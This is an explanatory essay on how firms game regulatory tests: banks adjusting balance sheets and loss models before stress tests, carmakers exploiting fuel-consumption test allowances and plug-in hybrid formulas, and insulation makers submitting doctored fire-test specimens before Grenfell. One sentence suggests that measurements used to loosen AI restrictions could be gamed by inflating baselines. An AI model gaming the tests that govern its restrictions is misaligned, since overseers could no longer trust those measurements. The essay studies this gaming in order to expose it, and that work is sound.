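The bank has raised no money, yet its ratio is 1.3 points higher both before and after the hypothetical recession. A change lasting only a few weeks affects all three years of the test, because the static balance sheet assumption carries the December portfolio through the whole period.

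The ratio falls by 5 points in both columns, a drop that supervisors call depletion. Selling a representative mix of risky assets raises the starting and final ratios equally. To reduce depletion as well, the bank would have to sell the assets that lose the most in the scenario.

A bank can cut risk-weighted assets by lending less or by moving into safer assets, as the ECB (2025) explains in discussing how banks restore their ratios after losses. Bonds suit a change of only a few weeks much better than loans do, because a bank can sell a bond and buy it back a month later, but can't easily do that with a loan to a local manufacturer.

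### What tested banks did in the months before

Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj had confidential supervisory data on 79 banks in the 2021 test and 95 in the 2023 test. They paired each bank with the most similar bank outside the test, matching on size, business model, riskiness and location, and compared how the two groups changed from quarter to quarter. Any year-end adjustments that both groups make cancel out in this comparison. The effect sizes below come from their March 2025 draft and June 2025 slides. The ECB published the final paper that August.

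Between September and December, before the test launched in January, the tested banks' CET1 ratios rose by 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) relative to those of the untested banks. If the test had affected banks only from its launch, the two groups' ratios should have moved in parallel until then.

That average combines very different results for strong and weak banks. Among the 25% of banks that later did worst in the test, the ratio rose by up to 2 percentage points, starting two quarters before the test. The 25% that did best showed no significant change. The weak banks cut their risk-weighted assets by about 5% and kept their capital roughly constant, much like the invented bank above.

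The two figures for the weak banks are not quite consistent, however. The tested banks had an average CET1 ratio of about 18%, and cutting the denominator by 5% would raise that to about 18.9%, a gain of less than half the reported 2 points. The weak banks may have started from a different ratio, and with only about 20 of them in each test the estimates are bound to be rough, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

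The timing makes window dressing a good explanation. Barbieri and colleagues found that the increases in both rounds faded while the test was still running, though they lasted somewhat longer in 2021. The tested banks' liquidity coverage ratio, which compares assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash with the cash it might need in a month-long crisis, fell by 30% before the tests. The stress test mainly measures solvency, so weaker liquidity had little effect on their results.

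The banks that prepared most also scored worst. Barbieri and colleagues suggest that these banks knew they were vulnerable. Between 40% and 50% of the banks in the bottom quarter of one test were there again in the next, and banks that had done badly before prepared more. They also take the low scores as a sign that the test identifies weak banks even when those banks adjust their balance sheets. That is plausible, but they measure performance by depletion, which in the invented example does not change when the bank sells bonds. A bank could therefore score badly on depletion and still succeed in publishing a higher ratio.

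The main weakness of the study is that supervisors test the big banks, so no untested bank is closely comparable. Even after matching, the typical tested bank was about 20 times as large as the untested bank it was paired with. Barbieri and colleagues control for size and national trends, and conclude that the effect goes beyond routine year-end adjustments. But large banks also have reasons to shrink in December that small banks don't, including the capital rules for systemically important banks.

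### Bonds came back and loans did not

A study of German banks avoids part of this problem because it covers a review that banks had not expected. On 23 October 2013, the ECB, which was about to start supervising the euro area's largest banks, announced that it would inspect whether 130 banks had valued their assets properly. This asset quality review would be followed by a stress test. Bank shares fell on the news. The review would cover balance sheets as of 31 December, so banks had ten weeks to prepare.

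In *Stressed Banks?*, Abbassi, Iyer and colleagues (2023) used monthly German records of each bank's holdings of every security and quarterly records of its larger loans. They compared the 25 German banks under review with the 25 largest German banks not under review.

In those ten weeks the reviewed banks moved into securities rated AA− or better. Relative to the other banks, their holdings of these safer securities rose by about 3.5% compared with their holdings of riskier ones. They cut the riskiest group, long-dated bonds without a top rating, far more sharply. They also shifted their lending towards safer firms, by 2.6% to 4.2%. Abbassi and colleagues put the combined shift at about €53 billion, of which €41 billion was lending. That equals 29% of the reviewed banks' equity.

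Abbassi and colleagues found no significant shift at the end of 2012 or 2014, when no test was coming, as there would have been if banks were only making ordinary year-end adjustments. They found a similar shift at the end of 2015, the reference date for the 2016 stress test.

After the review ended in July 2014, the banks bought riskier securities again until their holdings were as risky as before. Banks with more trading expertise did this more than others. But the banks did not resume lending to the riskier borrowers they had dropped.

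Only the securities trades count as window dressing. The change in lending made the banks safer for longer, but riskier firms that had depended on the reviewed banks, even productive ones, could not replace the credit elsewhere. Their sales and employment suffered for more than three years. Investment funds bought the securities that the banks sold in December and took on their risk.

### Year-end dips and the case for averages

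Global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, are those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and regulators make them hold extra capital. Regulators set the amount by scoring each large bank on 13 indicators of its size, complexity and connections with other banks. The scores fall into wide bands, and moving up a band adds between 0.5% and 1% of risk-weighted assets to the requirement. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is €2.5 billion to €5 billion. Banks report the indicators as of the end of the business year.

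Activity in some markets falls sharply at year-end, but that alone is weak evidence of window-dressing, because clients also trade less around Christmas. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) separated the two explanations by comparing the banks with most to gain against the others. It followed 70 of the world's largest banks every quarter from 2010 to 2022. Before the extra requirement took effect in 2016, banks that would have been just below a band's threshold behaved much like the others at year-end. Afterwards, they cut their over-the-counter derivatives, contracts that banks trade directly with other parties, considerably more than the others did.

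According to Naylor and colleagues, the rule caused a dip of about €30 trillion in the face value of these contracts, roughly 5% of the world total and about half of the whole year-end dip. This indicator makes up less than 7% of a bank's score. Naylor and colleagues are more cautious about repos (short-term loans against securities), where the link to the rule was less robust.

The dips change which banks have to hold more capital. In a 2023 study that Naylor and colleagues cite, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik recalculated EU banks' scores using data from the neighbouring quarters. They estimated that between 2014 and 2020 the dips lowered the capital requirement for up to 13 banks and kept three banks off the G-SIB list.

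The usual remedy is to replace the year-end figure with an average. If a bank cuts an activity by 10% for the last week of the year, the year-end figure falls by 10%, but a daily average over the year falls by only about 0.2%. An average of four quarter-ends protects much less, because a 10% cut at one quarter-end lowers it by 2.5%, and the same cut at all four lowers it by the full 10%.

Banks' leverage ratios, which compare capital with total exposures without weighting them for risk, offer some evidence that using averages discourages banks from shrinking their balance sheets at reporting dates. Some countries made banks calculate the ratio from daily averages, while EU banks could use quarter-end positions. Naylor and colleagues cite research by Aldasoro and others showing that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. In 2019 the Basel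 Committee, which sets international banking standards, asked banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside the quarter-end figures.

The committee proposed averaging the G-SIB indicators in March 2024. The IIF (2024), an association of financial firms, objected to daily or monthly averages. It argued that banks could hardly window-dress their scores, because each indicator is only weakly related to the total, and it called for more research. That argument is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of banks just below the thresholds. GFMA, IIF and ISDA raised a more persuasive objection about cost in a joint response, warning that frequent averages of some indicators would require substantial investment in data systems or give supervisors nothing useful.

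### Hiding the date

Regulators can also keep the date secret. The American stress test includes a global market shock, a hypothetical sudden fall in prices that the Federal Reserve applies to banks' trading positions on a single day. Risk.net's *In stress-test window-dressing, timing is everything* describes how banks may have avoided it. An anonymous whistleblower sent the magazine a May 2018 memo about a proposal for an American bank to swap assets temporarily with a European one. European and American tests fall at different times of year, so each bank could hold the other's risky assets while the other was being tested. The memo shows only that bankers discussed such a trade, but several bankers and regulators told Risk.net that some window dressing had always happened.

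The Federal Reserve chose the date of the shock from a range and told banks the date only when it announced the scenarios, usually in early February. Until 2017 the range ran from 1 January to 1 March. The Federal Reserve concluded that banks were still gaming the test, and in 2018 it moved the start of the range back to 1 October of the year before the test.

A wider range of possible test dates makes hiding assets more expensive. Risk.net reports that the cost of swapping shares for bonds rises by as much as 20 basis points as the fourth quarter approaches. If that is an annual rate, a rise of 20 basis points adds about €0.4 million to the cost of parking €10 billion of assets for a week, or about €8 million for all five months. A bank can still hide assets for part of the range, but covering half of it gives only about an even chance of success. Even €8 million may be worth paying if enough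 capital is at stake, which fits Risk.net's judgement that the change made window dressing costlier without ending it.

In June 2019 the EBA proposed its own floating date for the market shock, between 1 September and 31 December. Even with this change, European banks could still have taken in American assets in the years between European tests, which take place only every other year. The main balance sheet date for the 2021 and 2023 tests remained 31 December.

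### Changing the model

A bank finalizes its December balance sheet before it sees the stress scenario, so it can only guess which assets will do badly under it. It runs its loss models later, when it knows both the scenario and its own assets, which gives it a different kind of opportunity to game the test.

Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for signs that banks had used it between the 2014 and 2016 EU tests. They had no access to the banks' models, but the EBA publishes detailed projected losses, and from these they estimated an approximate model for each of 50 banks:

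log(l / (1 − l)) = α + β × F

Here l is the share of its loans that the bank expects to lose in a given country and year. F combines that country's growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario. α is the bank's general level of losses, and β measures how strongly those losses respond to the economy. Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the equation separately for each test. They could then run the 2016 scenario and assets through the 2014 model to estimate what a bank would have reported if it had kept its old model.

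On average, the old models would have produced additional losses worth 2.8% of a bank's CET1 capital. For the 20 banks that gained most from the changes, the average was 12%. In a shorter article, *How EU banks modelled their stress away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) estimate the effect on the banks' combined projected credit losses at around 28%.

Banks may have good reasons to update a model, and the new models predicted real losses about as well overall as the old ones. But the changes look suspicious because the banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the old models made the changes that reduced projected losses most. Changes in the riskiness of their loans did not explain this pattern. It was also stronger at banks that rely more on internal models to set their risk weights, which gives them more discretion.

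Some of this correlation could be a statistical artefact. The estimated loss from running the old model on the new scenario enters both sides of the comparison with opposite signs. If the estimate is too high for a bank, the increase it faced and the cut it made will both look larger than they were.

When the European Banking Authority published its 2016 stress test results, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses more, and so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. That cost should have fallen if investors had believed the loans were safer. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends, which are good for shareholders and bad for creditors. The market reaction is indirect evidence of the banks' motives, but it is hard to explain if the loans had simply become safer.

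The ECB (2019) has itself argued that a test built on banks' own models may be prone to gaming. The Federal Reserve calculates its published results with its own models and uses the same parameters for every bank, so a bank cannot tailor the models, though how much of them to publish is disputed. Banks can still learn what to expect. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research by Glasserman and Tangirala that found an almost perfect correlation between the losses projected for the same banks in the American tests of 2013 and 2014.

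### Whether the tests still make banks safer

A stress test that banks game can still do some good. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2021) examines the months in which supervisors question banks' projections. According to Barbieri and colleagues' summary, banks that faced more intense scrutiny later took less risk, and this effect was distinct from that of capital requirements. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the questioning, which a bank cannot avoid by making its December balance sheet look better.

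Barbieri and colleagues found that banks reduced risk more before the test than after it, and warn that earlier studies may have used a distorted baseline. If a bank looks unusually safe in December, its return to normal will look like an increase in risk during the test. This distortion would tend to hide a disciplining effect, so it is not an obvious reason to dismiss Kok and colleagues' finding.

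Some of the changes banks make before a test also last, most clearly the German banks' move away from riskier borrowers. In the 2021 and 2023 tests, the banks' portfolios became about 1% less alike beforehand and about 2% less alike during and after the test, even as the rise in capital ratios faded. Banks that own different assets are less likely to have to sell the same ones at once in a crisis. In the United States, however, Bräuning and Fillat (2025) found in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* that stress tests had made the largest banks' portfolios more alike, which they see as a danger to the financial system.

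### Dexia

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the EU stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Abbassi and colleagues mention it as a bank that failed shortly after passing. This doesn't show that Dexia gamed the test, because it could have passed a weak test without doing so.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Dexia had temporarily adjusted its balance sheet, its risky assets should have fallen at the end of 2010 and recovered in the following months. If the scenario was too mild, Dexia could have passed with its usual balance sheet, and other banks should also have looked healthier than they were. There is some evidence for the second prediction. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite work by Steffen and Acharya that used market prices to estimate capital shortfalls and found much larger ones than the 2011 test had. Widespread gaming could have contributed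 to that gap, but an average effect like the 0.2 points found before the later tests would explain little of a large gap.

The test also measured solvency, which gives little warning of a funding crisis. A bank that cannot renew its short-term borrowing can fail within days while its capital ratio still looks respectable. Averages and secret dates would not have helped, because they correct the balance sheet used in the test but do not change the scenario.

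## Cars designed for the fuel-consumption test

A carmaker can prepare a car for the test once and benefit for as long as it sells the model, whereas a bank has to adjust its balance sheet for every test. Between 2001 and 2017, the official CO2 emissions of new European cars fell by 30%. Most of that reduction did not occur on the road, although carmakers mostly stayed within the rules. A car prepared for the fuel test gets a low official figure because the test leaves out much of what makes a car use fuel. It does not have to behave differently outside the laboratory, as cars with Volkswagen's nitrogen oxide software did.

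Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions are nearly interchangeable measures, because almost all the carbon in the fuel leaves the exhaust as CO2. Since 2009, EU law has limited the average official CO2 figure of the new cars each maker sells. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the current penalty as €95 per gram per kilometre over the limit, multiplied by the number of new cars the maker registered that year. A maker that registers a million cars and exceeds the limit by one gram per kilometre owes €95 million.

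### The old test and its allowances

Until 2017 the official figure came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. The car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. It accelerated gently, kept its air conditioning off and stood still for about a quarter of the time, which suited stop-start engines. The rules also left the maker several choices:

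- **Road load.** The rollers have to resist the car as much as the air and the road would. To find out how much that is, engineers let the car coast in neutral on a track and time how quickly it slows down. A maker could choose a smooth track, a warm, still day and tyres that roll easily, and the laboratory then used the low resistance that resulted.
- **Vehicle preparation.** The car could start with a full battery, so the engine spent little fuel on generating electricity during the test. A driver has to replace that energy sooner or later.
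- **Temperature.** The laboratory could be anywhere between 20 and 30 °C. In the upper part of that range, the oil starts out thinner and the engine loses less energy to friction.
- **Tolerances.** The test driver could stay slightly below the scheduled speed, and the maker could declare a figure up to 4% lower than the one it had measured.

The savings multiply. In the following example only the 4% is a real figure, and the rest are invented:

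| Step | Reduction | CO2, g/km |
|---|---|---|
| Car without special preparation | | 150 |
| Road load measured in ideal conditions | 6% | 141 |
| Full battery | 2% | 138 |
| Warm laboratory | 2% | 135 |
| Driving slightly below the schedule | 1% | 134 |
| Declaring less than the measured value | 4% | 129 |

The final figure is 14% below the first. Researchers usually express the gap as a percentage of the official figure, which makes it 17% here. None of these steps requires a defeat device, and an inspector who objected to any one of them would be disputing a difference of only a few per cent.

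### How the gap grew

*From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 sources of data on about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, including fuel cards, motoring magazines and websites where drivers log their fuel. It found that real emissions exceeded official ones by about 8% for cars from 2001 and 39% for those from 2017. The gap grew little after 2015.

The gap between official and real-world fuel consumption became almost five times as large in 16 years. Part of the gap comes from hills, cold weather and motorway speeds that the test omitted, and drivers who log their fuel are not typical, but these factors would have had to change a great deal to explain that growth. The timing also points to the carbon rules, since official emissions fell by about 1% a year before the rules and about 3% a year afterwards. Carmakers met their 2015 target two years early. An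 earlier report in the same series found that the gap jumped when makers redesigned a model. A redesigned car goes through a new approval test, while its buyers probably drive much as they did before.

Reynaert and Sallee reached a similar conclusion from Dutch fuel-card records. Business drivers enter their odometer reading when they pay with the card, so dividing the litres by the distance gives each car's actual consumption. In the paper they published in 2021, they estimate that about 65% of the measured gains in fuel economy existed only in the laboratory.

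Two rough calculations from other data give almost the same share. Official emissions fell from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre between 2001 and 2017. Adding the gaps that Tietge and colleagues found gives about 184 and 165 on the road, so 33 of the 51 grams, or 64%, of the official reduction did not occur in real driving. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) compares combustion and hybrid cars built in 2009 and 2022. Official emissions fell by 28 grams, after converting the later figures to the old test's scale, but real emissions fell by only 10, so 64% of the official reduction was again missing on the road. The close match is partly luck because the periods differ, but the estimate doesn't depend on data from Dutch business drivers.

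### Whether buyers lose

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the average customer spends about €400 a year more on fuel than expected. In Reynaert and Sallee's model, a lower car price can more than make up for this extra cost to deceived buyers.

Suppose a carmaker can either meet a stricter limit with technology that costs €1,500 per car and saves the owner €1,200 of fuel over the car's life, or game the test for €50 per car. If competition makes prices reflect these costs, the buyer of the gamed car pays €1,450 less for it and €1,200 more for fuel, and so gains €250 despite having believed the label. People who suffer from climate change bear the harm, and governments that tax cars by their official emissions lose revenue.

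If the technology costs only €800, the same buyer saves €750 on the price and loses €450 overall. The argument holds when the rule makes manufacturers add technology that costs more than the fuel it saves. Some economists think buyers give too little weight to future fuel costs. If so, plenty of worthwhile technology would go unsold without a rule, and gaming would deprive buyers of it. Buyers also lose if the manufacturer keeps the saving as profit.

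Labels can also lead buyers to choose the wrong car. Buyers could still rank cars correctly if every label understated consumption by the same percentage, but the gap between official and real-world consumption varies. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, found average gaps for 2021 to 2023 that ranged from 9% for Toyota to 26% for Renault and Fiat, excluding plug-in hybrids. With those gaps, two cars officially rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres would use about 5.5 and 6.3 litres. Some of the difference may come from who drives each make. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, which allow for misled buyers, lower prices usually still matter more for the average buyer, but someone who chose the wrong car because of its label may well be worse off.

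### A better test, and a new gap

The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the NEDC in September 2017. It lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres, reaches higher speeds and has stricter rules for measuring road load. For cars that German drivers registered in 2018, Díaz and colleagues found a gap between real-world and official fuel consumption of 30% under the old test and about 8% under the new one.

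The cars themselves had not improved. *Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (Steinmetz, Onverwagt and Bhoraskar, 2025), a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, found that under the new test, official emissions relative to the weight of the car returned to their level of about six years earlier for petrol cars and ten years earlier for diesels.

The gap has since started to grow again, though more slowly than in the worst years of the NEDC. In the German drivers' data, it reached 11% to 12% in 2021–2023 and seems to have levelled off in 2024. Steinmetz and colleagues found gaps of about 15% for petrol cars and 10% for diesels in Dutch fuel-card data. They expect both gaps, which had been rising since 2022, to keep growing.

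### Declaring too much

The change from the NEDC test to the WLTP gave carmakers, who normally want a low official figure, a reason to want a high one. In November 2017 the European Commission proposed setting the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a starting point that would depend partly on each maker's average WLTP figure for 2020. Compliance up to 2020 still depended on NEDC figures, so a high WLTP figure carried no direct penalty.

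In July 2018 the European Commission disclosed that carmakers were declaring WLTP values higher than the ones they had measured. It also had evidence that some test cars had started with a depleted battery or run with the stop-start system switched off, both of which make a car burn more fuel.

If a maker's cars actually average 120 grams but it declares 126, a 15% cut sets its target at 107.1 grams instead of 102. At €95 a gram, the extra 5.1 grams are worth about €485 for every car it sells in a year when it would otherwise miss the target. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2019 therefore based the starting point on measured values instead of declared ones. This removes any padding added after the test, but it doesn't by itself correct a measurement from a badly prepared car.

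The later data fit this account but don't prove it. Steinmetz and colleagues found that the gap for petrol cars, in grams, was nearly constant for cars built from 2018 to 2020 and grew with every model year from 2021. They suggest that makers may have had an incentive to keep WLTP figures high until 2020. They also mention that the Netherlands cut its daytime motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 kilometres an hour in March 2020, which would have narrowed the gap for a while but does not explain why it widened afterwards.

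A firm may game the same metric downwards when the level decides whether it passes, and upwards when the figure becomes the baseline for a later target. Measurements used to loosen AI restrictions could have the same problem. An auditor who checks only for results that look too good will miss inflated baselines.

### Fuel meters in every car

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry a device that records their fuel use and distance driven. Garages read it during repairs, and inspectors read it during periodic checks if the owner agrees. Some cars send the data wirelessly. The newest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million cars and vans first registered between 2021 and 2024.

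For example, a petrol car that has burned 600 litres over 10,000 kilometres has used 6 litres per 100 kilometres. The Commission multiplies that by 22.78 to get 137 grams of CO2 per kilometre. If the official figure is 115 grams, the car's real-world emissions are 19% above the official figure.

Díaz and colleagues found the same average for cars registered in 2023, up from 18% for 2021, again excluding plug-in hybrids. This average is higher than the German drivers' 12%, probably because the meter data include company cars, whose gap has typically been about 8 percentage points larger than private cars'. The data cover only 13% of the combustion cars registered in 2023, compared with 41% for 2021, so the newest figures are the least certain.

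A carmaker cannot choose the route or the weather for these measurements, but it builds the meter and submits much of the data. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) therefore stresses the importance of accurate meters. Makers have to demonstrate that accuracy when a car is approved. According to the European Commission, the 2019 regulation on CO2 targets also requires national authorities to check official values by testing cars already in use.

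The law requires the Commission to assess whether it could use the meters to stop the gap from growing, by adjusting each maker's results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues propose lowering a maker's target in proportion to the growth, starting as early as 2027. If the gap grew from 18% to 19%, a target of 93.6 grams would fall to about 92.8. The adjustment would not correct for the original 18%. It would also create another baseline that could influence makers' behavior, because a maker with a wider gap in the reference year would show less growth later and so face a smaller cut to its target.

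### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. The WLTP measures the car in two modes. In charge-depleting mode, the car gradually runs down its battery, and in charge-sustaining mode the engine does most of the work and the battery stays roughly level. A weighted average gives the official figure:

official CO2 = U × CO2 while depleting + (1 − U) × CO2 while sustaining

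U is the utility factor. The regulation assumes that a car with that range will drive this share of its distance in charge-depleting mode. LeRaffl gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams with a utility factor of 75% and 120 grams with a utility factor of 25%.

Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times the official figure on the road. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) puts the ratio at six for 2024, with 145 grams on the road against 24 in the test. Including plug-in hybrids raises the average gap between real and official emissions for all cars with engines from 18% to 47%.

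The usual explanation is that owners charge less often than the formula assumes. T&E compares an assumed electric share of 84% with a real one of 27%, but this comparison overstates the drivers' responsibility. The 27% counts only distance driven with the engine off, while the utility factor counts all driving in charge-depleting mode, including when the engine runs.

Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, analysed the meters of about a million plug-in hybrids. The cars drove about 40% of their distance in charge-depleting mode. They used 2.8 litres per 100 kilometres in that mode and 7.4 in charge-sustaining mode. These averages allow a rough division of the gap:

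| | Calculation | Litres per 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| Official figure | | about 1.5 |
| Real consumption in each mode, assumed share | 0.84 × 2.8 + 0.16 × 7.4 | 3.5 |
| Real consumption in each mode, real share | 0.40 × 2.8 + 0.60 × 7.4 | 5.6 |

The last figure is close to the cars' actual average of 5.9 litres. By this calculation, the wrong assumption about charging accounts for about half of the gap, and higher consumption within each mode accounts for the other half. The split depends on the order of the steps, and correcting the charging assumption first would attribute somewhat more of the gap to it.

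The error in the assumed electric share is mostly the regulators' mistake. In *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, a letter to the Commission's president, Källenius and Zink (2026) point out that the actual share ranges from about 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia. They lead the European associations of carmakers (ACEA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA), so they have an interest in blaming the lack of chargers, but differences this large do suggest that charging conditions matter.

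But charging more often would not close the gap. Plötz and colleagues found that average consumption generally stayed at or above 2.8 litres however often drivers charged, still nearly twice the official figure. The regulation counts a car as being in charge-depleting mode if its battery runs down over time, and sets no minimum distance with the engine off. A maker can therefore fit an electric motor that can handle the gentle test but needs the engine's help on a motorway slip road. T&E blames weak motors for emissions of 68 grams per kilometre in this mode. If T&E is right, this is test-cycle optimisation, but cold weather and fast driving also start the engine, and no internal documents like Volkswagen's show what the designers intended.

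The formula also gives a car with a bigger battery a higher utility factor, and so a lower official figure, whether or not drivers use the extra range. T&E reports that the official average fell from 28 grams for cars registered in 2023 to 24 for those registered in 2024, while real emissions rose from 138 to 145. A maker could produce that pattern without intending to mislead, by fitting the batteries that the rule favours.

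### The fight over the correction

The EU decided to lower the utility factor in two steps, the first in 2025 and the second in 2027, or from late November 2026 for newly approved models. Plötz and colleagues estimated what the gap would have been for the same million cars under each version:

| Utility factor | Average gap in fuel consumption |
|---|---|
| Until 2024 | over 300% |
| 2025 and 2026 | about 100% |
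| From 2027 | about 40% |
| Needed to match ordinary combustion cars | about 20% |

Steinmetz and colleagues expect a much larger gap of about 200% in 2027. Their data come from Dutch business drivers, who drove only around a fifth of their distance on electricity in many of the models studied.

The second step would be expensive for carmakers. For a plug-in hybrid with 100 kilometres of electric range, Plötz and colleagues put the official figure at 53 grams after the first step and 73 after the second. If a tenth of a maker's cars are plug-in hybrids, the second step would raise its average by 2 grams. A maker already at its limit would then owe €190 million for every million cars it sold, unless it sold more electric ones.

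InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role* (2025) documents the early lobbying. In March 2025 the German carmakers' association (VDA) publicly called on the EU to suspend both steps. CLEPA, Toyota and the parts maker Valeo brought up the utility factor in meetings with Commission officials that spring or earlier, and ACEA wrote to the Commission's president in August. In the United States, the EPA had already delayed a similar correction from 2027 to 2031.

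In March 2026, Källenius and Zink, with the support of 18 national associations, sent a letter asking the Commission to keep the 2025 formula. They argued that the second step would threaten jobs and investment, and that most plug-in hybrids would exceed the 50-gram threshold for low-emission vehicles and so lose subsidies and other advantages. They also argued that newer models have longer ranges and so can drive more on electricity. Engine makers had a direct stake too. Horse Powertrain, which Renault and Geely own jointly, made its case in *How tighter PHEV utility factor requirements will harm the auto industry*. By February, at least one member state had also sided with the industry, calling for urgent reconsideration of the tighter factor in comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IX* (2026).

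T&E campaigned to keep the correction, and Díaz and colleagues recommended updating the factor regularly from meter data. Plötz and colleagues examined the VDA's alternatives, such as showing drivers their electric share on a screen or making them charge every 500 kilometres. They estimated that, out of roughly 140 grams per kilometre, the screen would save at most 7 and compulsory charging another 2 or 3.

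The industry's argument about jobs may be right, but it supports a looser limit or subsidies, neither of which requires an official figure that everybody involved knows is far too low. Lobbying for such a figure is not gaming, since it changes the rule openly, but it preserves the same gap between official and real-world fuel consumption.

On 28 November 2026, one day before the second step was to begin for new models, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to give makers time to invest and to encourage longer ranges. The average range was already 78 kilometres for cars sold in 2024, so the exemption could soon cover much of the market. It also gives makers a new threshold to design for,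 and the formula assigns the highest electric shares to cars above it. From 2030 the Commission intends to update the factor regularly from real driving data. A committee of member states is due to vote on the postponement on 8 December, according to LeRaffl, and the member states or the European Parliament can still object.

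## Unrepresentative samples and selective reporting

In specimen selection, the manufacturer either submits an item that differs from the one it sells, or tests the right item several times and reports only the best result. This needs no software like Volkswagen's, because the product on sale never has to detect a test.

A specially prepared sample is also easier to expose than Volkswagen's software was, because it can be enough to buy the ordinary product and repeat the laboratory test.

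The best-documented examples come from the public inquiry into the fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where 72 people died in June 2017. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the inquiry's final report, concentrates on three products. Arconic made the tower's outer panels, which were aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. These panels were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. Celotex made most of the foam insulation behind them, and Kingspan made about 5% of it.

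### What a pass allowed

English guidance offered two main ways to insulate the outer walls of buildings over 18 metres tall. Builders could use insulation that hardly burns, which the guidance called a material of limited combustibility, or they could use combustible insulation as part of a complete wall that had passed a large-scale fire test, BS 8414. Plastic foams like those made by Celotex and Kingspan were allowed only under the second option.

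For this test, the manufacturer has a full-size section of wall built, including the frame, insulation, outer panels and the barriers meant to stop fire rising through the gap behind the panels. Chakelian (2020) describes a six-metre-tall wall with aluminium panels on a steel frame. Technicians light a fire at the bottom. For a set time, the temperature measured by sensors higher up must stay below 600 °C, and flames must not rise over the top.

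A pass applied only to that exact combination of parts, because different panels might crack or melt and let the fire reach the insulation. Insulation makers wanted to sell boards for tall buildings in general, so a pass described honestly was worth little to them. Celotex and Kingspan both marketed their passes as if they covered the insulation itself. Jonathan Roper, the recent business graduate who ran Celotex's project, warned his manager that doing the right thing would mean re-educating the market, with "a huge campaign and probably a lawsuit".

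### Celotex's extra boards

In November 2013 Celotex estimated its chances of passing a fire test with different outer panels. It gave aluminium composite panels, the type later used at Grenfell, a less than 50% chance, even with improved fire barriers. It gave a more fire-resistant panel 80% and a cement board 90%. Celotex chose the panel it had rated at 80%, and failed the test on 14 February 2014. Flames rose over the top of the wall, and BRE, the laboratory running the test, stopped it after 26 minutes.

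For the second attempt, Celotex used outer panels 12 millimetres thick instead of 8. It also added 6-millimetre boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the level of the upper temperature sensors and at the top of the wall. Thinner outer panels covered these boards and kept the surface as even as possible. The wall passed on 2 May 2014.

The foam in the wall was Celotex's ordinary product, but the magnesium oxide boards were there only for the test. They protected the parts of the wall that determined whether it passed, and a builder would have had no reason to install them. The test report did not list them. Celotex asked BRE to remove a photograph that showed them. BRE left it in, but neither of the two colleagues who checked the report asked about the white layer in the photograph. Celotex then gave customers a shortened report without photographs. That August, it launched the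 insulation under a new name, RS5000, as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18 metres in height".

In April 2018 Celotex commissioned another test, of the wall described in the 2014 report, and said that it passed. The hidden boards may have been unnecessary, though one pass doesn't show how reliably the wall would pass. In 2014 neither Celotex nor its customers had a test result for that wall. The later pass also didn't apply to Grenfell Tower, where the builders put RS5000 behind panels that Celotex had expected to do much worse.

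### Kingspan's old result

Kingspan's insulation, K15, was part of a wall that passed a fire test in May 2005. Kingspan had chosen a cement-based board as the wall's outer layer to represent non-combustible panels in general, though nobody would install that board on a real building. In 2006 the company changed the foam's chemistry and manufacture and put small holes in its foil facing, but it kept using the 2005 result to sell the new version.

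| Date of test | Insulation in the wall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Old K15 | Passed |
| December 2007 to June 2008, four tests | New K15 | All failed |
| January 2014 | K15, version uncertain | Failed |
| March 2014 | Trial version | Failed |
| July 2014 | Trial version | Passed |

Ivor Meredith, who managed the testing at Kingspan, described the December 2007 test as a "raging inferno". BRE ended it early because the fire threatened the laboratory. Meredith told senior colleagues that the new foam burned very differently from the old one, but Kingspan went on selling it. The company never sold the version that passed in July 2014, yet the test report identified it only as K15. Kingspan relied on that report until October 2020. According to the inquiry, a wall with the newer K15 was first classified in June 2015, about nine years after Kingspan began selling that foam.

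Kingspan also selected specimens for a smaller test, which rates how a product's surface reacts to fire. It tested only the foil facing of K15, attached to a board that could not burn, and claimed the rating for the whole product. One of its employees called this "a bit of a cheat".

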